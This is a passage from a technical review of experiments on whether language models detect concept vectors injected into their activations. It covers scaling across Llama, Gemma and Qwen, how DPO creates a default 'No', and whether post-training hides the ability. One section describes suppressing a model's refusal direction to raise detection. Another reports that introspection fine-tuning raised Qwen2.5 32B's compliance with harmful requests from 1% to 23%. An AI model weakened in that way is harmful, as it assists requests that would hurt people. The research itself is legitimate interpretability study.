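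The average scores for strength comparison were 30.2%, 41.6% and 44.1% for the 1B, 3B and 8B models, all below the 50% expected from a model that ignored the injections and guessed. The 1B model must therefore have tended to choose the sentence with the weaker injection. The larger models' averages were higher because they showed less of this bias, so the rise should not be counted as a gain in accuracy, although the 3B and 8B models did reach 100% at their best settings.

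All three Gemma-4 models were well above chance at their best settings. When they compared injections of abstract concepts, their scores were about 85%, 90% and 95%. Hahami and colleagues conclude that introspection generally improves with scale, though not at every step. After they trained the 1B Llama model on sentence localization, its average exceeded that of the untrained 8B model, so its small size had not made the task impossible.

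### Two tests of the Qwen2.5 series

Two bloggers independently tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5 at six sizes and came to different conclusions. The net scores in the table come from ostegm, who tested four concepts at several layers and strengths. The other column comes from bamdad's *Same size, different mind*, which tested six concepts at one layer and one strength, both fixed in advance.

| Qwen2.5 model | Net score, several settings | Share of injection trials with a claimed injection, one setting |
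|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −34.8 points | 13.0% |
| 1.5B | −12.8 points | 2.3% |
| 3B | +28.4 points | 17.6% |
| 7B | +31.3 points | 30.6% |
| 14B | +41.1 points | 2.3% |
| 32B | −48.8 points | 47.2% |

The net scores rise steadily up to 14B and then collapse, mostly because of the scoring. The 32B model often replied that as an AI it had no thoughts or feelings, and ostegm's grader counted that reply as a false positive on control trials. Lindsey's rules don't count it as one, and under them the 32B model would score about +16 points. Leaving out all such replies gives +20, which is still half the 14B model's score.

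The 32B Coder version, which never refused, scored highest, at +58.5 points. According to ostegm, this means that introspection improves all the way to 32B and that training hides it in the chat version. That may be right, but the comparison is between a programming model and general-purpose ones. The 14B Coder version might also beat the ordinary 14B model, in which case size would explain less of the lead.

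The stricter test showed no such trend. None of the six chat models named the right concept in any of its 216 injection trials. Claims to notice something rose and fell as size increased, and the 14B model, the best of the chat models in ostegm's series, made hardly any. Only 0.5% of the 0.5B model's answers were coherent. The 32B Coder version named the concept in 5 of 216 trials, which is weak evidence that it differs from the chat version. If the two were equally good, all five successes would come from the same model about one time in 16.

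Besides the range of settings, the two tests differ in their question and, it seems, in their grading. ostegm asked whether the model noticed anything unusual about its processing and seems to have graded the answer more leniently. As an example of a concept breaking through, ostegm quotes a reply that first denies noticing anything and then describes a feeling of joy. Lindsey's grading would count this reply as a failure.

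In an earlier attempt by bamdad, every model scored zero, including the Coder version, and all the control trials looked normal. But the test could not have detected introspection in any model, because the injections were between 4 and 18 times weaker than Lindsey's and changed the model's next-word probabilities hardly more than a random vector did. The zeros are therefore not evidence that introspection requires a model larger than 32B.

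### Larger models that score lower

Larger models often do no better than smaller models from other families, which suggests that size is not the main cause. In the experiments of Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, detected between 4.3% and 31.7%. Neither model gave a false positive in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Models of similar size also differ. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B performs best among open models of similar size.

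A harder version of the localization task gave a similar result. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled words or at none, and allowed "none" as an answer, so models had to decide whether an injection had occurred as well as where. Qwen3-4B located 54.5% of injections, Llama 3.1 8B 44.3% and Gemma-3-12B 66.0%. Qwen, the smallest model, did better than Llama and was also much better at recognising trials without an injection (89.4% correct, against 62.8%). The choice of labels made a larger difference than the choice of model. Llama located 72% of injections when the labels were the digits in order, and 27% when they were number words in random order.

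Two models of nearly the same size can react in opposite ways to the same prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, scoring each by its average accuracy on trials with and without an injection, where 50% is chance. With the explanatory text, the 72B Qwen model scored 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for the 32B Coder version. The difference looks like an effect of size, although the 72B model is also not a Coder version. Llama scored 75.2% without the text and 37.9% with it, which is below chance because it said yes more often when nothing had been injected than when something had.

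Larger models seem to have no advantage on a different kind of task, reporting the activity of their own neurons. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), models learned to do this, but performance generally stayed level or fell as model size increased. Individual neurons may be harder to read in larger networks. Whatever the reason, better localization in larger models does not imply better access to every kind of internal state.

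A mid-sized model that scores higher than a frontier model also may not be better at introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B detected tampering with its activations at a higher rate than Lindsey had found for Claude, with very few false positives. But it also reported such tampering when the irregularity was in its input, so it might have scored higher because it readily reports anything strange.

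### What else changes with size

Models in the same family differ in more than size. Developers sometimes use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model might learn to answer like the larger model without acquiring the internal connections behind those answers, or it might perform better than other models of its size. Either effect would distort a comparison between sizes. Hahami and colleagues do not say how the smaller models in their series were made. Their Llama series also mixes two releases, since the 8B model is Llama 3.1 and the others are Llama 3.2.

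The 1B model may also have failed for a reason unrelated to introspection, such as trouble with numbered lists. Researchers could check this by printing one sentence in capitals and asking the model for its number. If it also failed that test, its score on injected thoughts would be weak evidence about its access to its own states.

Model size is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gemma-4 26B uses about 4 billion, roughly as many as the 4B model it is compared with, so its 5-point lead could come from its larger total but not from more computation per token. Qwen3-235B has nearly nine times as many total parameters as Gemma3-27B, so its higher detection rate on several prompts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* fits a trend of detection improving with size. But it uses only about 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than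 Gemma3-27B, and by that measure the result counts against the trend.

Injection strengths are not equivalent across models either. Hahami and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length before multiplying it by the strength, but the activations to which the vectors are added vary in length across models and layers. The same nominal strength may therefore be too strong for one model and have little effect on another. Lederman and Mahowald used strengths of 3.5 to 6 for Qwen and 7 to 10 for Llama, because Llama did not detect many injections at lower strengths.

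Scaling the vector to the length of the activations helps, but Rubin and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee equal disruption. Ferrara tried to match the disruption itself by adjusting the alteration until it changed a model's next-word probabilities by a chosen amount. According to the documentation for *OWMI*, the study's software, this came within 1.1% of the target for a 7B-parameter Qwen model but overshot by 41.2% for a Mistral model of the same size.

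The choice of injection layer can affect results more than model size does. In Rubin and colleagues' trials, the base version of OLMo 3 32B located the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when they injected at the first layer, and 37.7% when they injected six layers later at the same relative strength. This difference is about twice that between the best scores of Llama 3B and 8B. Injecting at the same relative depth in every model, as bamdad did at 60%, may therefore favour some sizes over others.

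## Base, fine-tuned and preference-trained checkpoints of one model

Checkpoints of a single model share their size and pretraining, so if two of them behave differently in an introspection test, the training between them must be the cause. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* makes the most detailed comparison of this kind. The researchers gave Lindsey's injection test to Gemma3-27B before and after post-training, and to OLMo-3.1-32B at every stage its developers have published. They computed new concept vectors for each version, so a base model could not fail because its vectors came from another version.

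### Base models say yes with or without an injection

Base models have no chat format, so the researchers wrote the conversation as plain text, with "User:" or "Assistant:" before each turn. The base version of Gemma claimed an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, at every injection strength up to 4. The base version of OLMo also made many false claims.

None of the base Claude models that Lindsey tested had a net score above zero, and their false positive rates were fairly high. The Gemma result is stronger evidence because it does not depend on whether the model named the right concept.

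If a character in a text says he can plant thoughts in an AI and asks whether it notices one, "yes" and "no" are both plausible continuations. The rate of about 40% may therefore reflect how often the AI says yes in similar training text. A model could answer this way whether or not it could detect the injection.

### OLMo from stage to stage

Supervised fine-tuning did not help. At an injection strength of 4, OLMo's SFT checkpoint had a net detection score of −11.5 points, meaning it claimed injections more often when there were none than when there was one. False positives first fell to about zero after DPO, and the DPO checkpoint scored +9.8 points. It therefore detected roughly one injection in ten, and it also named the concept in 3.5% of trials. The paper places the change at DPO and does not attribute a further one to the reinforcement learning that produced the final model.

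The SFT model's score of −11.5 could come from injections garbling its answers rather than making it deny them, because the grader counted garbled answers as "no". Suppose a model says yes 60% of the time on both kinds of trial, but a fifth of its answers on injection trials are garbled. It will score 48 − 60 = −12 points without distinguishing the two kinds of trial. A model that never says yes scores zero, so part of the rise from −11.5 could come from saying yes less often overall. A score above zero requires the model to say yes more often on injection trials than on control trials, so an overall drop in yes answers cannot explain the rest of the rise.

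### How preference training works

In DPO, each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response and a rejected one. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model assigns to a response y, and π_ref(y | x) the probability that a frozen copy from before the training assigns to it. The change that training has made to the response's log-probability is

g(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

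and the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ( β · [g(preferred) − g(rejected)] )

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start both changes are zero, so the loss is −log σ(0) = −log(1/2), or about 0.69. If training raises the preferred response's log-probability by 5 and lowers the rejected one's by 15, the difference is 20. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(2), or about 0.13. A larger β reaches the same loss with a smaller difference, so the model tends to stay closer to the frozen copy.

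The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so training can reduce it by making the rejected response less likely as well as by making the preferred one more likely. The SFT loss, −log π(preferred | x), rewards imitation of the preferred response and has no term for a response to avoid.

### Which part of the training matters

To find out which part of DPO produced the change, the researchers trained OLMo's SFT checkpoint further in several ways. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Each run made one pass through 5,000 preference pairs from OLMo's own data in batches of eight, for 625 updates. The table also includes the two official checkpoints and one run that started from the base model.

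| Training | Net score, detection only | Detection with correct identification |
|---|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 points | 1.7% |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 points | 3.5% |
| DPO | +14.4 points | 7.0% |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 points | 5.8% |
| Different loss comparing the same pairs | +14.3 points | 6.8% |
| DPO on the base model, without SFT | +8.4 points | 2.4% |
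| DPO with randomly shuffled preferences | +0.6 points | 3.6% |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points | 1.0% |
| SFT on preferred responses | −13.5 points | 4.6% |
| SFT on preferred responses, held close to the original | −15.6 points | 4.8% |
| SFT on rejected responses | −16.2 points | 4.6% |

The paper concludes that the contrast between responses is the main driver of the gain. The score hardly changes without the frozen copy, and another loss that compares the two responses works as well as DPO. Keeping the model close to its starting point does not explain the gain, because SFT with that constraint still fails. The model also has to learn a consistent preference in the right direction, since the runs with shuffled and reversed preferences used contrasts too and neither produced the ability.

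This suggests that the preferred responses share something that helps on the injection test, and it does not seem to be tied to one subject. The preference data covers eight domains, including code, mathematics, science and safety. When the researchers left out one domain at a time, the score stayed between +8.3 and +14.2 points, so no single domain is necessary. Training on one domain alone gave between +3.8 ± 2.7 points (safety) and +14.9 points (multilingual data). Every domain is sufficient according to the main text, but none is according to the caption to the results. The safety result is the most doubtful. If DPO worked mainly by teaching the model to deny having thoughts, we would expect safety data to do better.

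SFT on the preferred responses led to correct identifications in 4.6% of injection trials, more than in the official DPO checkpoint (last column of the table). The SFT runs failed because they claimed too many injections on control trials. As with the helpful-only Claude variants, a model that often answers yes will also name some injected concepts correctly. DPO's advantage is that the model's yes answers start to depend on whether there was an injection.

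Although SFT on general responses failed, SFT on the injection task itself can work very well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a Qwen2.5-32B model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false positives after Rivera and Africa fine-tuned it to notice them. The same paper warns that such training may install a mechanism specific to that task. This concern applies less to the DPO runs, which used ordinary preference data and did not train the model to report injections.

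### A default "No" that an injection can switch off

The researchers also looked for the parts of Gemma's post-trained version that produce the "yes". Each layer contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's activations separately. They replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average output when nothing was injected. Replacing the MLP output in layer 45 of 62 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

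To see what these MLPs compute, the researchers used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate an MLP and split its computation into many "features", each usually active for a recognisable kind of text. The researchers selected the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "No" and called them gates. In ordinary text, the most important gate is active just before an emphatic no, as in "a resounding NO". During the injection test, it is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger.

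In the proposed mechanism, an injection first activates features called evidence carriers in the layers just after it. There are hundreds of thousands of these, and different concepts activate different ones. The evidence carriers then suppress the gates, which removes the support for the default "No" and allows the model to answer yes.

Interventions at both steps support this account. When the researchers reset the gates on injection trials to their values from control trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injection-trial values on trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect something up to 25.1% of the time. Features that pushed towards "Yes" had no measurable effect in either direction. Removing the influence of the evidence carriers on the most important gate roughly doubled its activity. No small group of carriers was decisive, since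 the researchers had to reset 441,000 of them to reduce detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

These results make it less likely that the model reports injections because of a general push towards answering yes. If a vector triggered detection by pushing the answer towards yes, the opposite vector should push it towards no. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often and injected the difference between the two vectors, once in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection. This is better explained by a default "No" that many different disturbances can suppress, which also explains how a model can detect some injections while making almost no false claims.

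The mechanism is weaker evidence about whether the model represents its own state. A circuit that responds to any irregularity could work the same way, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that accurate detection may involve nothing more. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change is still introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

Zou and colleagues also doubt the method, because a transcoder only approximates the model's computation and its features may not match it. They instead studied attention heads, the separate units within an attention component, in the three post-trained models from their localization task. In each model, sets of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model named a position or answered "none", and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. Resetting the middle-layer heads to the values they had without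 an injection suppressed the reports, even when the later heads still carried the location.

This result independently supports a mechanism that controls whether the model reports anything, but it places the mechanism in attention, whereas no single head mattered in the Gemma study. The difference may come from the tasks. In the Gemma study, the injection was still active at the token where the model began its answer, so an MLP could respond to it there. Zou and colleagues injected at an earlier word, and only attention can carry information from one token to another.

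To link the mechanism to post-training, the Gemma researchers compared the base and post-trained versions. The drop in gate activity under injection was much weaker in the base model, and no single MLP stood out as one did in the post-trained model. The paper's summary calls the circuit "absent in base models", which is a little stronger than the gate finding supports. The transcoders came from the post-trained model, so they may describe the base model less accurately. The MLP test avoids that problem, but the base model said yes equally often with and without an injection, so there was no successful detection to trace to a particular layer. The internal evidence therefore adds less to the behavioural result for the base model than for the post-trained one.

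### Does post-training create the ability?

A base model might detect injections but fail the test because it does not answer as an assistant. The plain-text format alone probably doesn't explain the failure, since the post-trained version of Gemma still detected injections without its chat template and made no false claims. OLMo's SFT checkpoint is stronger evidence against the assistant-role explanation, because it had already learned to answer as an assistant and still could not tell injection trials from controls.

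Base models do much better when the question does not call for a yes or no. The base version of OLMo 3 32B could usually name the altered sentence out of nine when the injection was at the first layer. Rubin and colleagues also followed this ability through pretraining. After 8.4 billion tokens, a simple classifier could identify the altered sentence from the activations with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were still at chance (11.1%). The model became able to report the sentence later, but still before post-training.

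Rubin and colleagues ended their prompt with "Answer: SENTENCE" and considered only the digits from 1 to 9 as answers. A base model can complete such a line without acting as an assistant or deciding how much evidence justifies a "yes". Their result rules out the broad claim that base models can't report anything about changes to their activations. It doesn't contradict the finding that yes-or-no detection emerges with DPO, because, as they note, they did not test that kind of detection.

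In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on checkpoints from different training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B. They disturbed the model's activations on a sentence with dropout, which sets a random share of them to zero and scales up the rest, or with random noise, instead of using concept vectors. Neither disturbance stands for a word, so neither should push the model towards a particular topic.

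When the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked the model which one it was, the base model did better than chance, and all later checkpoints exceeded 95%. A model could also pass this test if it tended to pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question. The researchers checked for this in eight post-trained models, including OLMo, by asking easy questions such as which sentence was about animals. The models still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly over a range of strengths at which they could locate the disturbance.

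The yes-or-no version, which showed the model a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed, gave a different result. The base model answered at chance in both conditions, as Gemma's base model had. OLMo said "No" more often after DPO and again after reinforcement learning, including on other questions without a clear answer, such as whether a coin the researcher had flipped landed on heads. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO made the model more reluctant to say yes when uncertain, without lowering its sensitivity. If so, the SFT checkpoint must already have had some sensitivity to these disturbances.

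DPO may therefore have improved OLMo's score on the injection test by changing the model's threshold for saying yes. A threshold change could turn a negative net score into a positive one if some injections look like strong evidence for an injection and others like evidence against one. Injections may vary in this way, since concept vectors differ greatly in their effects, and Gemma's detection rates range from 0% to 100% depending on the concept. In the standard model behind d′, the sign could not change, because an injection adds the same amount of evidence on every trial and a sensitive observer therefore says yes more often on injection trials at any threshold.

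Suppose that the evidence on control trials follows a bell curve, and that injections leave its average unchanged but double its spread. The share of yes answers at a threshold t, measured in standard deviations of the control curve, is then

control trials: 1 − Φ(t)  injection trials: 1 − Φ(t / 2)

where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t. At a lenient threshold of t = −0.5, the model says yes on 69% of control trials and 60% of injection trials, for a net score of −9 points. At a strict threshold of t = 2, the rates are 2% and 16%, for a net score of +14. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the threshold has changed. The two scores are close to those of OLMo before and after DPO.

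The example shows that the sign can change without a new ability, but not that this is what happened. Researchers could test the explanation by using the logits of "yes" and "no" to set every checkpoint to the same false positive rate, say 1%, and comparing detection rates. If the SFT checkpoint detected as many injections as the DPO checkpoint, DPO would have revealed an existing ability. If it detected only about 1%, DPO would have created the ability to distinguish injection trials from control trials, at least for this question.

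For now, DPO probably builds on something already present, since 625 updates on ordinary preference data seem unlikely to create a way of detecting injections from nothing. The weak gates in the base model suggest that post-training also adds something. Both findings make sense if pretraining provides traces of a disturbance and some means of reporting them, while post-training provides the default "No" that a strong trace can override. This default would lower the false positive rate and make the remaining yes answers informative.

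Other evidence of a hidden ability is less relevant to this dispute. Lederman and Mahowald, like Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, found signs of detection in the middle layers of models that went on to answer no. Those models had already gone through post-training, so the results cannot show whether the signal was there beforehand. Neither can the large gains that the Gemma researchers obtained by removing refusal or by training a single added vector.

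### How much of the recipe is known

DPO explains much less of Gemma's performance than of OLMo's. The official post-trained version of Gemma scored +38.2 points, compared with −2.7 for the base model. When the researchers applied the same light DPO to the base model, using OLMo's preference pairs, the best result was +4.6. That gain of 7.3 points is less than a fifth of the gap between the two official versions.

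The scores also depended on β. For OLMo, β = 0.1 gave the score of +14.4, while 0.01 gave +5.8 and 0.5 gave −0.3. For Gemma, β = 0.1 gave −4.9, and only much lower values gave positive scores. DPO can therefore produce the ability in both models, but not reliably across settings. Choosing the best of three slightly overstates the Gemma result.

Longer training or different preference data might close much of the gap, or Gemma's post-training may include something else that matters more. The researchers suggest that it involves stages or data they could not replicate. They also say they did not identify how post-training causes the change, even in OLMo. The experiments show that preference training can be enough for modest detection, but not that it is the main source of the ability in every model.

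Evidence from other families is mostly indirect. The researchers ran a related comparison on Gemma, Qwen2.5, Yi, Ministral and OLMo, using preference pairs about whether a model has internal states. They report that SFT on the same data did not reproduce the gains from DPO and often led to indiscriminate claims of detection. This supports the difference between the two methods, but it cannot show when the ability first appeared, because these models had already completed their post-training. Fornasiere and colleagues found that most of their eight post-trained models, from six families, answered yes more often as the disturbance grew stronger, with at most 12.6% false positives. They followed the stages of training only in OLMo.

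The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from OLMo's last training stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. This stage made the model even more inclined to say "No" to unclear questions. Since it came after DPO in the only model tested, it is unknown whether reinforcement learning could produce yes-or-no detection in a model that had not already acquired it.

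## How much ability post-training hides

OLMo began to distinguish injection trials from control trials after preference training. But post-trained models may still detect more than they report, because they have also learned to deny having thoughts. To measure how much ability this denial hides, researchers have modified post-trained models, or only their prompts, and checked whether detection increased.

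Some of these changes are better evidence of a hidden ability than others, because they differ in how much the model could learn from them. A new prompt changes no parameters, and suppressing refusal alters the model without giving it examples of the task. But fine-tuning on thousands of injections could create an ability the model didn't have before.

### Suppressing refusal

Refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that suppressing this direction in the post-trained Gemma3-27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at an injection strength of 2, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injection trials in which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Earlier results from helpful-only Claude variants had suggested such an effect, but those variants differ from production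 models in more than refusal.

The choice of injection strength makes the gain look larger. The researchers used a strength of 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths, but the unaltered model does best at 4, where its net detection score is +38.2 points. The altered model's net score of +56.5 is about 46 points above the unaltered model's score at the same strength, but only 18 points above the unaltered model's best. Much of the gain therefore comes from the altered model reporting weaker injections.

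Suppressing refusal did not remove the gates that support Gemma's default "No". They still became less active under injection, and the MLP in layer 45 still mattered most. The refusal direction is also nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates concepts Gemma usually detects from those it usually misses. Refusal therefore seems to hold back reports through a separate mechanism.

The researchers repeated the experiment on four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, judging detection from the logits of "yes" and "no" instead of from written answers. The five models' largest gains in net score at any setting ranged from 14.6 points (OLMo-3.1-32B) to 58.2 (Gemma). At strength 2, Gemma gained 32.9 points on average and OLMo gained almost nothing. Suppressing a random direction to the same extent mostly left the score unchanged or lowered it, so general damage to the model does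 not explain the gains. The figures are rough because each setting had only 10 control trials and the largest gains come from the best of many settings.

### More sensitivity or a lower threshold?

Refusal makes a model say no, so suppressing it might raise detection only by lowering the threshold for saying yes. We can check this with d′, but d′ has no finite value when the false positive rate is 0%, as observed for the unaltered model. The table therefore uses two small false positive rates that could have produced the observed zero.

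| Assumed false positive rate before | d′ before | d′ after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.81 | 1.91 | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 1.85 | 1.81 | 2.16 | 0.55 |

If the true rate was 0.5%, sensitivity rose by about a third while the threshold fell. If it was 0.1%, sensitivity did not rise at all, and the lower threshold accounts for the whole gain. The same calculation gives the detection rate that the unaltered model would reach if its threshold allowed 7.3% false positives:

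detection = Φ( d′ + z(7.3%) )

This comes to 45% in the first case and 65% in the second, compared with the 63.8% that the altered model achieved.

Telling the two cases apart would take many control trials. If there are no false positives, a researcher needs about 600 trials to rule out a false positive rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. The rate also depends on the prompt's wording. The prompt numbers each trial, and the observed rate of zero comes only from trials numbered 1 to 10. When the prompt said "Trial 30", the model reliably claimed to detect a thought about apples.

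The calculation assumes that injections add the same amount of evidence on every trial, which is doubtful for Gemma. If injections doubled the spread of the evidence, lowering the threshold to the same point would raise detection only to about 25% or 34%. More of the gain in detection would then come from higher sensitivity.

In both cases, post-training hid some ability. If only the threshold moved, the unaltered model already had all the evidence it needed but did not make the report. If sensitivity also rose, refusal had also been making the answers depend less on that evidence.

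### Teaching a model to affirm inner states

The same researchers also tried to use training to counteract denial. They applied DPO to the finished versions of the five models, using about 1,000 pairs of responses in each run. In one set, the preferred response affirmed having internal states, and the rejected one gave the standard denial. In a second, more cautious set, the preferred response claimed that the model has something that plays the same role in it as a feeling does in a person. None of the pairs mentioned injected thoughts.

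Further sets served as controls. The preferred responses were emotional rather than flat in one set and tentative rather than firm in another, while a third used ordinary preference pairs on general subjects. The two affirming sets gave the most consistent improvements. At strength 2, the cautious version raised the net score in all five models and the direct version in four, with false positives staying near zero. The emotional set also raised detection but sharply increased false positives, and the tentative set had no effect.

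The controls make it unlikely that the models had merely learned to talk more expressively about themselves. A model trained to affirm inner states might also report injected thoughts when there were none, and these models mostly did not. As with refusal, a lower threshold for reporting could still explain part of the improvement, because a false positive rate near zero can rise several-fold and still be too low to notice.

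A different test found no such benefit. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a direction that stands for pain into Llama and Qwen models while they read and answered a neutral task. The models then described what had changed by choosing pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. Ferrara also tested Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of added weights, that other researchers had trained to remove the habit of denying feelings.

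When asked a question modelled on the usual injection prompt, Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter reported a pattern without emotional character in 90% to 96% of trials in every condition, including trials without an injection. The unaltered model never gave this answer, and neither version named pain. When the injection stayed active during the question and the answer, at about the strength used in the original research on the pain direction, the model with the adapter still named pain in only 1.9% of reports. Yet a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness in the model's activations with at least 98% accuracy.

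Removing a model's denial can thus change what it says without making its answers depend on its internal state. Ferrara's results show that a model can have a strong internal trace and be willing to talk about its inner states, yet still report them inaccurately. They are compatible with the gains in Gemma, because the models, the type of injection and the form of the question all differed.

### A single vector added on every trial

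*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports a smaller change to Gemma that had a larger effect. The researchers trained one vector and added it to the output of a single MLP on every trial, with or without an injection. The training used 400 concepts and rewarded the answer "Yes" with the right concept on injection trials and "No" on control trials. On 100 concepts not used in training, the best vector raised detection by 74.7 points and detection with correct identification by 54.7 points, with no false positives.

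It is much harder to attribute this gain to a lower threshold. In the equal-spread model, a rise of 74.7 points requires the least movement if it runs from about 12.7% to 87.4%, and even then the threshold must move by

z(87.4%) − z(12.7%) ≈ 2.29 standard deviations.

If nothing else had changed, a false positive rate of 0.1% would have risen to at least 21%. To stay below 1%, the rate would have had to start at about two in a million. So unless the equal-spread model is badly wrong, the vector must have made the language model's answers more sensitive to injections.

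The vector also cannot detect an injection by itself, because it is the same on every trial. It even improved detection when the injection came in a later layer than the vector. The model must therefore be using its own weights, which the training left unchanged, to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one.

The test on new concepts was only partly new to the model. The injection trials used new concepts, but control trials contain no concept, so the model had effectively practised answering "No" to them. The vector may also have put an existing computation to a new use, because later layers respond to combinations of inputs and a constant shift can change which combinations they respond to. The experiment shows that the trained network contained a usable route from injection to report, but that route may never have served this purpose.

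The vector works partly by pushing the model towards "YES", which is visible in the middle layers, and it also suppresses the most important gate. It makes answers shorter and more assertive, and it brings out one kind of self-knowledge but weakens others. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it had written a reply itself, it spotted prefilled replies 36.3% of the time without the vector and 16.1% with it. False alarms fell only from 5.6% to 3.1%, so d′ dropped from about 1.24 to 0.88. Gemma also became less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer, with the rate falling from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another.

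### Changing only the prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without further training, ending the injection before they asked the question. With a plain prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding the text about how a model could access its earlier states, which included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, raised these figures to 0.8% and 39.9%.

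False positives quadrupled, so the threshold may have fallen somewhat, but this explains very little of the rise in detection. If we treat the probabilities as rates, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.13 with the plain prompt (at most 0.3, allowing for rounding) and 2.15 with the text. At the original sensitivity, a threshold that allowed 0.8% false positives would have given a detection rate of only about 1%.

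To find where the signal was before the text revealed it, the researchers read next-word probabilities from every layer, as Lederman and Mahowald did. They had injected the concepts in layers 21 to 42 of 64. The probability of "yes" began to differ between trials with and without an injection around layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability approached 100% with an injection. The difference then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers, and with the plain prompt it almost disappeared before the output.

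This looks like suppression, but the cause is unknown. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues propose three explanations but don't test them. Post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, pretraining may have taught it that AI systems have no such access, or the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. Reading the base model's layers in the same way would help, because if the signal faded there too, post-training could not be what hides it.

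With the same text, accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection was 84% when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, compared with 70% when the description was correct. This suggests that the text didn't work simply by giving the model accurate information. Asking more vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient gave 68% accuracy without any added text and 84% with meaningless Latin filler. But the vaguer question is easier, because the injected concept may really be more prominent in the model's activations, and the model can report this without recognising that anyone intervened.

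The added text also made it easier to recover which concept was injected, raising the recoverable information near the end of the network from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The maximum for nine equally likely concepts is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. But the highest figure, 1.66 bits, came from a prompt under which the model's yes-or-no answers were near chance. A concept can therefore be readable in a model that can't tell whether there was an injection, so finding a readable concept is not evidence that the model's ability to detect injections is being suppressed.

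### Training on the task itself

Direct training produces the highest scores. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven chat models to report when a concept had been injected and to name it. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. None of the trained models reported an injection on trials without one.

| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Correct concept after |
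|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

The larger model did better in both families with two sizes, but Gemma with 9 billion parameters also beat Llama with 70 billion. The training lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1% before. This increase fits the idea that refusal and introspective reports work against each other, but other light fine-tuning also weakens refusal, so the link may be incidental.

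Hahami and colleagues trained three Llama models on sentence localization, choosing the injection layer at random for each example. The smallest model went from least to most accurate. Averaged over all tested layers and strengths, accuracy on ten sentences rose from 9.6% to 60.6% for the 1B model, from 14.4% to 34.7% for the 3B model and from 16.8% to 28.3% for the 8B model.

These results don't show that small models introspect better once trained, because the training injected concepts only in layers 0 to 15. That range includes all 16 layers of the 1B model, but only about half of the 3B model's 28 layers and the 8B model's 32. The test covered every third layer of the full network. If the larger models remained at chance in the layers the training left out, their averages over the layers it included would be about 51% for the 3B model and 44% for the 8B model. The models would rank in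 the same order, but the gaps between them would be much smaller.

The training settings may also have been a poor fit for the 8B model. Three of the six training variants listed in an appendix left this model at exactly 10%, which is chance and below its starting score. Before this training, the 3B and 8B models had already reached 100% at their best settings, so the training could only widen the range of settings at which they succeeded.

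Hahami and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to strength comparison, which the training did not include. The 1B model's average rose from 30.2% to as much as 52.2%, mostly because it no longer tended to pick the weaker injection. The result in the best setting is more convincing evidence of transfer, since accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%.

### Revealing an ability or installing a detector

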